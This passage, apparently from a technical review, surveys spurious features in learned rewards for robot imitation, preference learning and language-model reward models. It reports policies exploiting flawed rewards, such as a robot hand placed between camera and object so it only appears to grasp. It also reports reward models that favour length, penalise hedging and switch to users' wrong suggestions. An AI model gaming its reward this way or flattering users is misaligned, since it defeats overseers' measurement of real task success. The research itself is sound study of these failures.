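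Incomplete sets can still be useful. According to Żołna and colleagues, TRAIL improves on the standard method whenever the designer knows of some irrelevant aspect of the data. Designers can also use such sets to audit a finished discriminator.

### Features that stay reliable across settings

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) replaced the designer's choice of frames with a statistical criterion. The method assumes that the data come from several settings, and that a causal feature predicts the label equally well in all of them while a spurious one does not. The settings might be different experts whose demonstrations have been pooled, or successive versions of the policy if the training algorithm keeps old behaviour in memory.

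The method adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. If L is the loss in one setting when the discriminator's output is multiplied by a number w, the penalty is the square of the derivative of L with respect to w at w = 1. It is zero when no rescaling of the output would improve the fit in that setting. A feature that indicates the expert strongly in one setting but weakly in another would need a different scale in each, so the penalty discourages the discriminator from using it.

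The results on simulated locomotion were good but uneven. With ten expert trajectories and an algorithm that learns from stored behaviour, the penalty raised the true reward of a four-legged walker from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. A two-legged runner improved from 942 to 2,353, though its expert scored 9,019. A generic gradient penalty reached 3,292 on the walker and 1,983 on the runner. With a different algorithm, which learns only from current behaviour, the gradient penalty did better on the runner, scoring 4,118 against 2,788. Ovinnikov and Buhmann also report a consistent benefit in a simple navigation task, but in their own results the unpenalised version of standard adversarial imitation beat all four strengths of the penalty when the discriminator was updated twice per round.

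The locomotion tasks contained no planted spurious feature. The improvement may have come from removing spurious correlations or from making training more stable in general, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiments also used no images, which the researchers left to future work.

A constant difference between expert and agent is a more basic problem. When the settings are successive versions of the policy, the gripper's colour identifies the agent equally well in every one, while the height of the block becomes less useful as the agent improves. Judging features by their stability would therefore suggest that the colour is the causal one. Constraining sets can handle this case because they use knowledge about the task that the correlations do not provide.

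### Imitating an expert that looks different

A separate line of research studies agents that must learn from expert videos known to differ from their own camera images in lighting, colour or body shape. Every frame then gives the discriminator an easy cue for telling expert from agent.

*Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2024) presents C-LAIfO, a method that assumes the designer knows what kind of mismatch to expect and can imitate it. C-LAIfO makes two randomly altered copies of a short video sequence and trains an encoder to give the copies similar codes, while keeping the codes of different sequences apart. If the alterations change brightness, the encoder learns to ignore brightness. The discriminator receives only the codes. Under a lighting mismatch, C-LAIfO scored 895, while an earlier method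 given the same alterations scored 65. On a harder colour mismatch (labelled Full), C-LAIfO scored 509, with wide variation between runs.

C-LAIfO's performance depended heavily on the choice of alteration. It struggled with the lighting mismatch when the researchers removed the alterations, and also when they used a broad mixture of brightness, colour and geometric changes. A designer needs to know what differs between the two settings to choose the right alterations, and is unlikely to think of randomising a cue such as memorised block layouts.

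Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, removed appearance from the input instead. Their method compares consecutive video frames and replaces each pixel with +1 if the logarithm of its brightness rose by more than a threshold, −1 if it fell by more than the threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the whole scene becomes α times as bright, the factor cancels:

log(αI_t) − log(αI_(t−1)) = log I_t − log I_(t−1),

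where I_t is the pixel's brightness at time t. A shift of one pixel between the two frames keeps the outlines of stationary objects visible. No network has to learn to ignore the lighting, because the calculation discards it.

After 500,000 training steps on the Full mismatch, this method scored 898 and C-LAIfO scored 203. C-LAIfO's earlier score of 509 came after two million steps, so part of the advantage is faster learning. On a door-opening task with changed lighting, C-LAIfO scored higher, 150 to 111. Ramazzina and colleagues note that their method has trouble when appearance matters to the task. The lifting experiment with extra blocks is such a case, because the robot has to find the red block and the conversion discards colour. The conversion would also keep the outlines of all three blocks, so a discriminator could still memorise the layouts.

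Other methods need footage of random behaviour from both settings, as does one version of TRAIL's constraining sets. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation*, combined dual feature extraction with image reconstruction to separate behaviour from appearance. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, trained an encoder so that a second network could not classify encoded frames by setting, and used decoders to check that the image could still be rebuilt from the encoding. Their agents had different bodies from their experts. A simulated cheetah that learned from videos of a walker averaged a true reward, based on forward speed, of 4.54, against 2.78 with the method of Choi and colleagues. When a walker learned from videos of a cheetah,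 the scores were 2.84 and 0.12, respectively.

Kim and colleagues also found that hiding the setting was not enough. When expert and random behaviour barely overlapped, the discriminator classed almost any behaviour that differed slightly from random as expert. They therefore trained another network to score expert frames by time, from 0.5 at the start of a demonstration to 1 at the end, and combined its output with the discriminator's. This directs the agent towards later stages of the task, but it assumes that later frames are better, which would be false if a recording continued after the expert had finished.

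Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, replaced the discriminator with two networks. One translates the agent's images into the expert's visual style. The other, trained only on expert videos, predicts the next frame, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the agent's actual next frame. Both networks stay fixed while the agent trains, so the reward can't come to depend more on the scene as the agent improves. The tasks varied the agent's colour or body, and the method outperformed the other methods on most of them. Two adversarial baselines did poorly and trained unstably, even when they used the same strong RL algorithm.

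This method moves the risk to the translator. Yang and colleagues found that a modest drop in translation quality ruined performance on a pole-balancing task. They also tested the reward on recordings of a real robot arm, where it matched the true reward well, but they did not train a real robot with it.

### Limiting what the discriminator can see

A designer can also leave most of the scene out of the discriminator's input. Wiliński and colleagues note, for language models, that the class of discriminator determines which differences the reward can detect. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applied this idea to a 7-billion-parameter robot policy that receives images and written instructions. The discriminator compared the policy with recordings of a more capable teacher, but it received only eight joint positions from the arm, so it had no access to lighting, colours or background objects. With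 no true reward in training, the policy's success rate at putting an object on a plate rose from 26.2% to 76.6%, compared with 93.8% for the teacher.

An earlier version, whose discriminator also saw the robot's actions, separated teacher from student with an accuracy of 0.998, but the policy succeeded in only 25.4% of attempts. The narrower input may not explain the later improvement. A version with joint positions alone succeeded in only 26.2% of attempts until the researchers greatly increased the policy's learning rate, and they did not try the wider input at the higher rate. The near-perfect accuracy does fit the block experiments, where a discriminator could identify the agent without providing a useful reward.

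Irrelevant cues can be present even without images. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained a discriminator on positions, velocities and actions from a robotic table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. They then took expert examples and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's score, D, fell steadily with distance, as it should for a player who stays near the ball, but only from 0.52 to 0.50 over the whole range, which corresponds to rewards of about 0.73 and 0.69. The agent learned to sit passively near the centre.

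Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have used the size of the actions instead. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the agent could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. A discriminator that relied fully on this difference should have been almost perfect, but the actual discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%. This may be because the researchers froze it whenever it became too accurate on the agent's data. The agent controls the size of its actions, unlike the colour of a gripper, so a stronger reward for small actions could have removed the difference.

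A narrow input can omit causal features along with spurious ones. Zhu and Wang's discriminator received no information about the object or the plate. In one recorded episode, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. The robot's success rate fell from 76.6% to 58.6% when success was measured at the end of each episode. The teacher's rate also fell, from 93.8% to 77.3%, so the missing information may not be the cause. But the discriminator could not directly detect that the object had been taken away, because its reward depended on the arm's position and not the object's.

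## Rewards learned from comparisons of robot behaviour

A reward fitted to comparisons, unlike a discriminator, usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so any dependence on a spurious feature is present from the start of that training. Tien and colleagues measured the resulting damage in simulated tasks for which they knew the true reward.

### Three tasks with a known true reward

In the reaching task, an arm with two joints must move its tip to a target. The true reward is lower when the tip is farther from the target or the arm applies more torque. In the feeding task, a robot carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In the scratching task, a robot must scratch an itch on a patient's arm, which means touching the right spot, moving the tool between touches and not pressing too hard.

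The preferences were synthetic. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 at each step. This produced 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. They paired every trajectory with every other, which gave 52,326 training comparisons, and used the true reward to label the better one in each pair. Another 60 trajectories supplied 1,770 test comparisons. The researchers fitted a small neural network to the training comparisons, trained one policy on its scores and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three runs.

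| Task and test accuracy | Policy trained on | Score under learned reward | Score under true reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 82.7% |
| Feeding, 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99.0% |
| Scratching, 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1.3% |
| | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97.0% |

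On every task, the learned reward gives the worse policy the higher score, so the fault lies in the reward rather than in RL. A simulated running task shows the opposite case. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 1,237 by the true reward, while the policy trained on the true reward earned 3,447. The learned reward also scored the first policy lower, at 191 against 816, which points to a failure of RL.

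The data were less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The 52,326 pairs contain only 324 trajectories, all from one expert with different amounts of noise. The test trajectories were generated the same way, so they were unlikely to include the behaviour that RL later produced.

### What the failing policies did

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher angular velocity, and the reward model gave velocity a small positive weight. This weight had little effect on scores in the training data. If the weight were 0.1 per unit of velocity, for example, a difference of 2 units between two training trajectories would change the score by 0.2, but spinning 50 units faster would add 5. The model correctly scored a motionless folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both. It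 also rewarded torque at one joint, which the true reward penalises.

The feeding reward tracked signed distance because the training data contained far more states on the near side of the mouth. The policy still fed the patient in 60% of attempts, perhaps because the path to the back of the head passes the mouth.

The scratching reward contained the same mistake about signed distance. It also gave positive weight to two action components that drive the arm's last joints. The resulting policy kept the tool near the itch and turned the end of the arm in circles. The training data contained flailing, which the reward model correctly scored below scratching, but the policy flailed in a different way.

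### Saliency maps

Tien and colleagues identified these weights with gradient saliency maps, which show how quickly a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. For a learned reward r̂ and an input xᵢ, this rate is the derivative ∂r̂/∂xᵢ. The researchers computed it by running a trajectory through the reward network and, with the weights held fixed, backpropagating from the output to the inputs. They did this at every time step and also recorded how widely each input varied. Both measurements were necessary because the derivative for velocity was small, and only velocity's enormous range during the spin explained the high score.

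In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps to examine rewards fitted directly to true reward values, an easier problem than learning from comparisons. In a small grid world, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The true rule compares the goal's position before a move with the agent's position after it, but the saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. The researchers guessed that the model gave 1 whenever no goal block was visible, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested this with constructed images and found that the reward was close to 1 when the goal block was deleted and close to 0 when there were two goal blocks and the agent stood on one of them.

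This reward was wrong but still produced a good policy, even in a new grid world with goals in both corners. Michaud and colleagues point out that it would fail in a world where the agent could destroy the goal blocks. A saliency map can therefore reveal that a reward depends on a feature without showing whether that dependence will lead to a bad policy. Potential shaping similarly changes a reward's values without changing the best policy.

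They also examined learned rewards for Atari games with occlusion maps, made by blurring one region of the image at a time and recording how much the output changes. In the submarine game Seaquest, the most important region was the score display. It changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the model did not have to learn anything about the game itself. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, so the learned reward depended on the ball instead.

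### Distractors, capacity and noisy labels

Tien and colleagues varied the conditions one at a time. Removing distractor features, which are inputs with no effect on the true reward, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. Performance fell almost linearly as the number of distractors increased. Removing them did not help on the feeding task, because the learned reward misused the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

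Larger reward networks helped consistently only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In the reaching task with the same amount of data, performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. With small datasets, larger networks made the policies worse.

For label noise, the researchers simulated four kinds of imperfect rater:

- a rater who chooses at random with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model
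- a rater who gives slightly less weight to the earlier parts of a trajectory
- a rater who skips a comparison when both trajectories are poor
- a rater who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time

Policies did much worse with noisy labels, although the noise was modest and test accuracy stayed high. The rater who followed the Bradley–Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. For that rater and the rater who skipped poor pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

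When the food was hidden from the reward model, feeding succeeded in only 4% of attempts. The scratching reward had all the inputs it needed, but its saliency map stayed nearly constant over time. A correct reward would respond differently to the same movement at different moments.

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. The first was a penalty for behaviour unlike the training data, with a separately trained discriminator estimating the difference. The penalty did not help at any strength they tried, and the policy also exploited the discriminator's errors. The second was to collect new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old data, and updated both the reward and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low. They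 call this a preliminary exploration, so more thorough updating between rounds might still work.

### EPIC and the choice of test behaviour

EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares two reward functions without training a policy on either. It first removes differences that potential shaping could produce. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of behaviour and converts it into a distance:

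D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the distance unchanged.

The distance between the same two reward functions can change with the behaviour used to compute the correlation. Let d be the spoon's position, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, and let the true reward be −|d| and the learned reward be −d. Ignoring the shaping correction, the distance over positions 1, 2 and 3 is 0, because both rewards are −1, −2 and −3. Over positions −1, −2 and −3, the true reward is still −1, −2 and −3, but the learned reward is 1, 2 and 3, so the distance is 1.

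The same reversal appears in Tien and colleagues' comparison of a larger and a smaller reward network. The larger network's scores for the policy's behaviour were essentially unrelated to the true reward, with a distance of 0.707, which corresponds to a correlation of zero.

On the training data, the reward fitted to noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one fitted to perfect labels (distances of 0.136 and 0.165), but on the policy's behaviour it was further away (0.164 and 0.130). These differences are small, since all four distances correspond to correlations of about 0.95 to 0.97, and they are weaker evidence than the drop in policy performance.

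When the reward model could not observe the food, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.684 even on the training data, compared with 0.165 for a model with full information. EPIC would therefore have exposed the fault before any policy training. But it requires a known true reward, so it is mainly useful on benchmarks, as Michaud and colleagues note.

### Reward confusion in recorded data

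In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied the same fault, which they called reward confusion. "Offline" means that raters compare trajectories from a fixed set of recordings. They built six small grid worlds with known spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. A successful agent walks to the goal and stops, so calm water accompanies success in the recordings, although stopping anywhere would calm it. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place, the correct door is usually in the upper wall, or the key is usually yellow.

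The researchers limited trajectories with low returns to 10% of the data, because recordings from real applications contain few costly failures. This makes confusion more likely, because it leaves fewer trajectories that stop in the wrong place, which would show that calm water is not the goal.

Results varied greatly between runs. In a task that required crossing a gap in a row of lava, standard preference learning earned an average of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five runs. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the variation to whether a run learned the spurious goal. A good policy from one run would therefore be weak evidence that the next run would also succeed.

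Chen and colleagues' remedy, IMPEC, ranks trajectories from best to worst. It picks the trajectory whose rank should most reduce uncertainty about the reward, has the rater make enough comparisons to place it, and infers how it compares with all the others. If A beats B and B beats C, the rater doesn't have to compare A with C. In the lava task, IMPEC raised the average return to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. In a separate set of 25 runs, failures fell from six to two, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and expect noise to be a problem for the method, since one wrong answer can misplace a trajectory relative to many others.

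More data also helped standard learning, but it still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons and needed 1,500 to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300.

### Rewards computed from camera images

The reward models in these experiments on reaching, feeding and grid worlds received lists of numbers, such as positions and forces. Many reward models for real robots receive video, as do the people who label the data. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case from 2017 in which people watched a robot hand on a screen, from a single angle, and judged whether it was holding an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The labels themselves were wrong, and more labels from the same camera would have repeated the error. The developers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

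By 2026, researchers often replaced the human rater with a vision-language model, which uses images to estimate how far the robot has progressed with a written instruction. General-purpose models can do this poorly. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on such a model's scores for a nut-assembly task received increasing predicted reward but never completed the task.

Models trained on robot data do better. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate episodes from 1 to 5. On a real robot, RL with its ratings raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. But the model's accuracy varied, with an average error of 0.67 points across the whole benchmark and 1.39 points on recordings from one two-armed robot.

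Evidence is mixed on whether irrelevant changes to a scene affect learned rewards. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes reward models trained on large robot datasets as prone to visual overfitting, meaning that they fail on scenes that look different but mean the same. *RARM* (2026) reports that its own model's progress estimates changed little when the researchers added glare, a green tint or a black box, or tilted the viewpoint. However, they edited the frames of only one successful recording and did not optimise a policy against the model, which might have exposed a weakness.

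Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, tested how learned video rewards affect policies by adding several of them to the sparse reward that each simulated benchmark already supplied. On 12 tasks from one benchmark, the supplied reward alone led to 56.8% success. Adding a reward based on video prediction lowered this to 39.9%, and adding one based on a video diffusion model lowered it to 13.1%. Their own method, which tries to separate task-relevant changes from other visual variation, reached 94.3%, but it also learned from a much broader collection of videos, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the separation. The two declines show that a bad learned reward can lower success even when the policy also receives a correct one.

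Elapsed time is another correlated feature. Many reward models learn from successful demonstrations in which frame t of T is labelled t/T. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that such labels encourage scores to rise smoothly with time, although real progress is often uneven. A common test can miss this because it measures the correlation between a model's scores and the frame number in successful videos, so a model that only estimated elapsed time would get the highest possible result.

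*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on both progress labels and comparisons of trajectories. When a version was trained on progress labels alone, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with time on simulated tasks, but its final scores for successes and failures differed by only 0.11 on average. Adding comparisons and failed trajectories raised the difference to 0.46, while the correlation rose only slightly, to 0.98. The researchers also cut every training clip to eight frames so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality.

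A reward can also depend on how someone words the instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept 2,390 real-robot trajectories fixed and rewrote their instructions without changing the true reward. When the rewrites changed a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave 30% of trajectories a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another. The figure was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 11% for the larger RoboReward model. Part of RoboReward's advantage may come from its training data, which shares sources with the benchmark's recordings.

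### The right action on the wrong object

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that a reward model can have high accuracy and raise a robot's success rate, yet still make a particular failure more common. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper drawer further in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion.

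On the initial policy's behaviour, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The overall figure was higher because wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17% of all failures, and in the others the robot had achieved little, which made them easy to recognise. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 76%.

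Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because their mean rewards, 0.64 and 0.61, were far above the mean of 0.32 for all attempts. Under a strong KL penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. Training therefore replaced attempts that achieved little with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube that started in one particular position, whichever cube it was. When the decoy started there, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, training with the same reward model eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success above 80%. If they had tested only the second arrangement, the reward model would have seemed excellent.

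These findings seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's held-out accuracy and the performance of policies trained on it. The difference is probably due to the range of models compared. Lee and colleagues compared an untrained model with versions at several stages of training, so the models differed widely in accuracy, and these differences predicted large differences in performance. Tien and colleagues compared models that were nearly all accurate, and Luo and colleagues broke the average down. Held-out accuracy can be used to identify a bad reward model, but not to choose between good ones.

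Luo and colleagues also built a corrected reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer. Moving the wrong drawer or cube then earned no reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training on the corrected reward eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. The method needs a simulator during training, but the resulting drawer policies kept their advantage on the physical robot.

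Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but these came from different tasks across the dataset. A model may be able to detect such a mismatch from the scene or the type of action, without learning which of two drawers an instruction means. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the same scene.

In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) created examples of this kind by editing images of successful attempts. They kept a frame's progress label if the edit only changed the background, added an irrelevant object or partly blocked the view, and made the label negative if the edit showed the robot handling the wrong object. Policies trained with the resulting reward succeeded in 71 of 80 insertions on a real robot. The success rate alone cannot show that wrong-object failures became rarer, because in the drawer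 experiment those failures rose along with the success rate.

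## Length, tone and format in language-model reward models

In a simulator, researchers can return a cube to its starting position without changing the rest of the scene. They can rarely change the length of a text without changing something else, which makes it harder to show that a reward model relies on length and harder to decide whether it should. By 2023, several research groups had noticed that language models write longer answers after RLHF, but most attributed this to the RL algorithm.

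### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how reinforcement learning (RL) increases answer length on three datasets. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the better of two answers to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers under different instructions, for example to be unhelpful in one of them, so nobody had to label which was better. RL raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

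To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after RL within each bucket. Suppose short answers earn 0, long ones earn 1, and training changes the mix from 80% short to 80% long. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but the reward within each bucket stays the same, so the whole gain comes from length.

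Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into buckets by length, averaged the reward gains within buckets, weighted by the number of answers, and divided the result by the total gain. By this measure, 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD was unrelated to length. The figure for Stack is probably higher because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few buckets contained both. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty. The share of the gain unrelated to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The total gain on WebGPT also fell from 0.82 to 0.20.

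Next, they replaced the learned reward with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer half as long as the target earns 0.5. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, all language models, compared each resulting policy with the starting model. The table shows how often the panel chose the new policy, with its average answer length in brackets.

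| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RL on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| RL on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no RL | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons. Part of the reason may be that the simulated annotators like long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. That can't be the full explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than RL on length did, and the annotators liked it less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference, because it discourages repetition and other padding. A policy that has to write more while staying close to ordinary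 text may end up describing things more fully.

### From a slight imbalance to a strong correlation

Changes to the RL step slowed the growth in length but never stopped it, so Singhal and colleagues examined the reward models themselves. They measured the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
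|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Even a small imbalance in the labels can produce correlations this strong, because correlation doesn't measure the size of the model's preference for length. Suppose a reward model for WebGPT learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would give the longer answer a lead of log(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.23, which is a weak preference. But all the variation in its scores would come from length, and if the reward rose linearly with length, the correlation would be 1 however gentle the slope. A high correlation therefore means that the model has learned little else. The accuracy figures for WebGPT support this, since the reward model beat the rule "choose the longer answer" by only about six points.

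A weak preference for a spurious feature is enough to skew a policy. If nothing else in the reward is easy to improve, RL can keep pushing the policy toward that feature for small gains in reward.

To find the source of the reward model's preference for longer answers, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data. They recorded the margin by which the model scored the preferred answer above the other. This margin stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model learned little from them. Raters had usually preferred the longer answer in pairs the model ranked correctly by a wide margin, and nearly always the shorter one in pairs it ranked wrongly by a wide margin. Singhal and colleagues concluded that training may be dominated by a small number of easy examples in which the longer answer is the preferred one.

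Two further experiments only partly support this explanation. When the researchers trained new reward models on low-confidence examples, about half of each dataset, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. They also balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, though accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation remained at 0.62. Even in balanced data, the pairs in which the longer answer wins may still be easier to learn.

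### Leading reward models in 2026

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models that were at or near the top of public rankings, along with one from 2023 based on a model called DeBERTa. The length test used grade-school maths problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

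| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The old model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and it favoured longer ones. The newer models penalise long answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to overcorrection. Penalising padding is reasonable, since it doesn't help the reader, but the penalty can outweigh correctness.

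A reward model can penalise padding and still give higher scores to longer answers on average. Skywork-Llama-8B gave padded answers lower scores, but on a broad benchmark its rewards had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. That benchmark pools answers to different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers than others. Among candidate answers to the same general-purpose prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Singhal and colleagues found correlations five to seven times as large in 2023, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the reward models and prompts were different.

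Expressions of doubt had a larger effect. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the old model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B chose a hedged correct answer over a direct wrong one only 46% of the time.

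The reward models usually penalised hedging in wrong answers too, although a hedge should improve a wrong answer's score. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version in only 2.4% of cases. However, AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured the hedged version 63% of the time on one dataset of questions with plausible wrong answers. The penalty also depended little on the reward model's own ability. On the maths problems, the four newer models preferred the direct wording of the correct answer more than 99% of the time, whether or not they could identify that answer among the alternatives.

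Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding the user's suggested answer to the question. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models switched to it in 24% to 63% of cases. Skywork-Qwen-8B switched least often, while AllenAI-Llama-8B switched in 58% of cases, nearly as often as the old model. When the suggestion was correct, Skywork-Llama-8B agreed with it only 89% of the time, although it had answered all of these questions correctly without one.

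The order of the options in a question also affected accuracy, even though the reward model scores each answer separately. When the question listed its options in a sentence, moving the correct one from first to last changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24 points on maths problems but made no difference on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The newer models generally favoured options near the start, while the old model favoured the last option.

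To test for the effect of writing style, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and correlated these figures with the rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the styles of particular language models, some positive and some negative. Reward models may be responding to familiar phrasing, but the researchers did not hold content fixed, so answers typical of one language model may also have differed in quality. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for hedging, where the two answers differed only in a few words.

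### Jargon, vagueness and human opinion

A model's preference for a feature isn't necessarily an error, because people may share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the same pairs of responses as the models (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each.

A language model made each pair by rewriting an answer twice. It first added the feature, for instance by replacing plain words with technical ones, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consists of the two rewritten versions, so any general improvement or damage from rewriting affects both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

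Four reward models trained on a widely used public preference dataset often disagreed with the human majority. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across all the preference models in the study, which also included three language models acting as judges. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. The presence of a feature correlated slightly negatively with the human choice (−0.12 on average over the five features) but positively with a strong reward model's choice (+0.36 on average).

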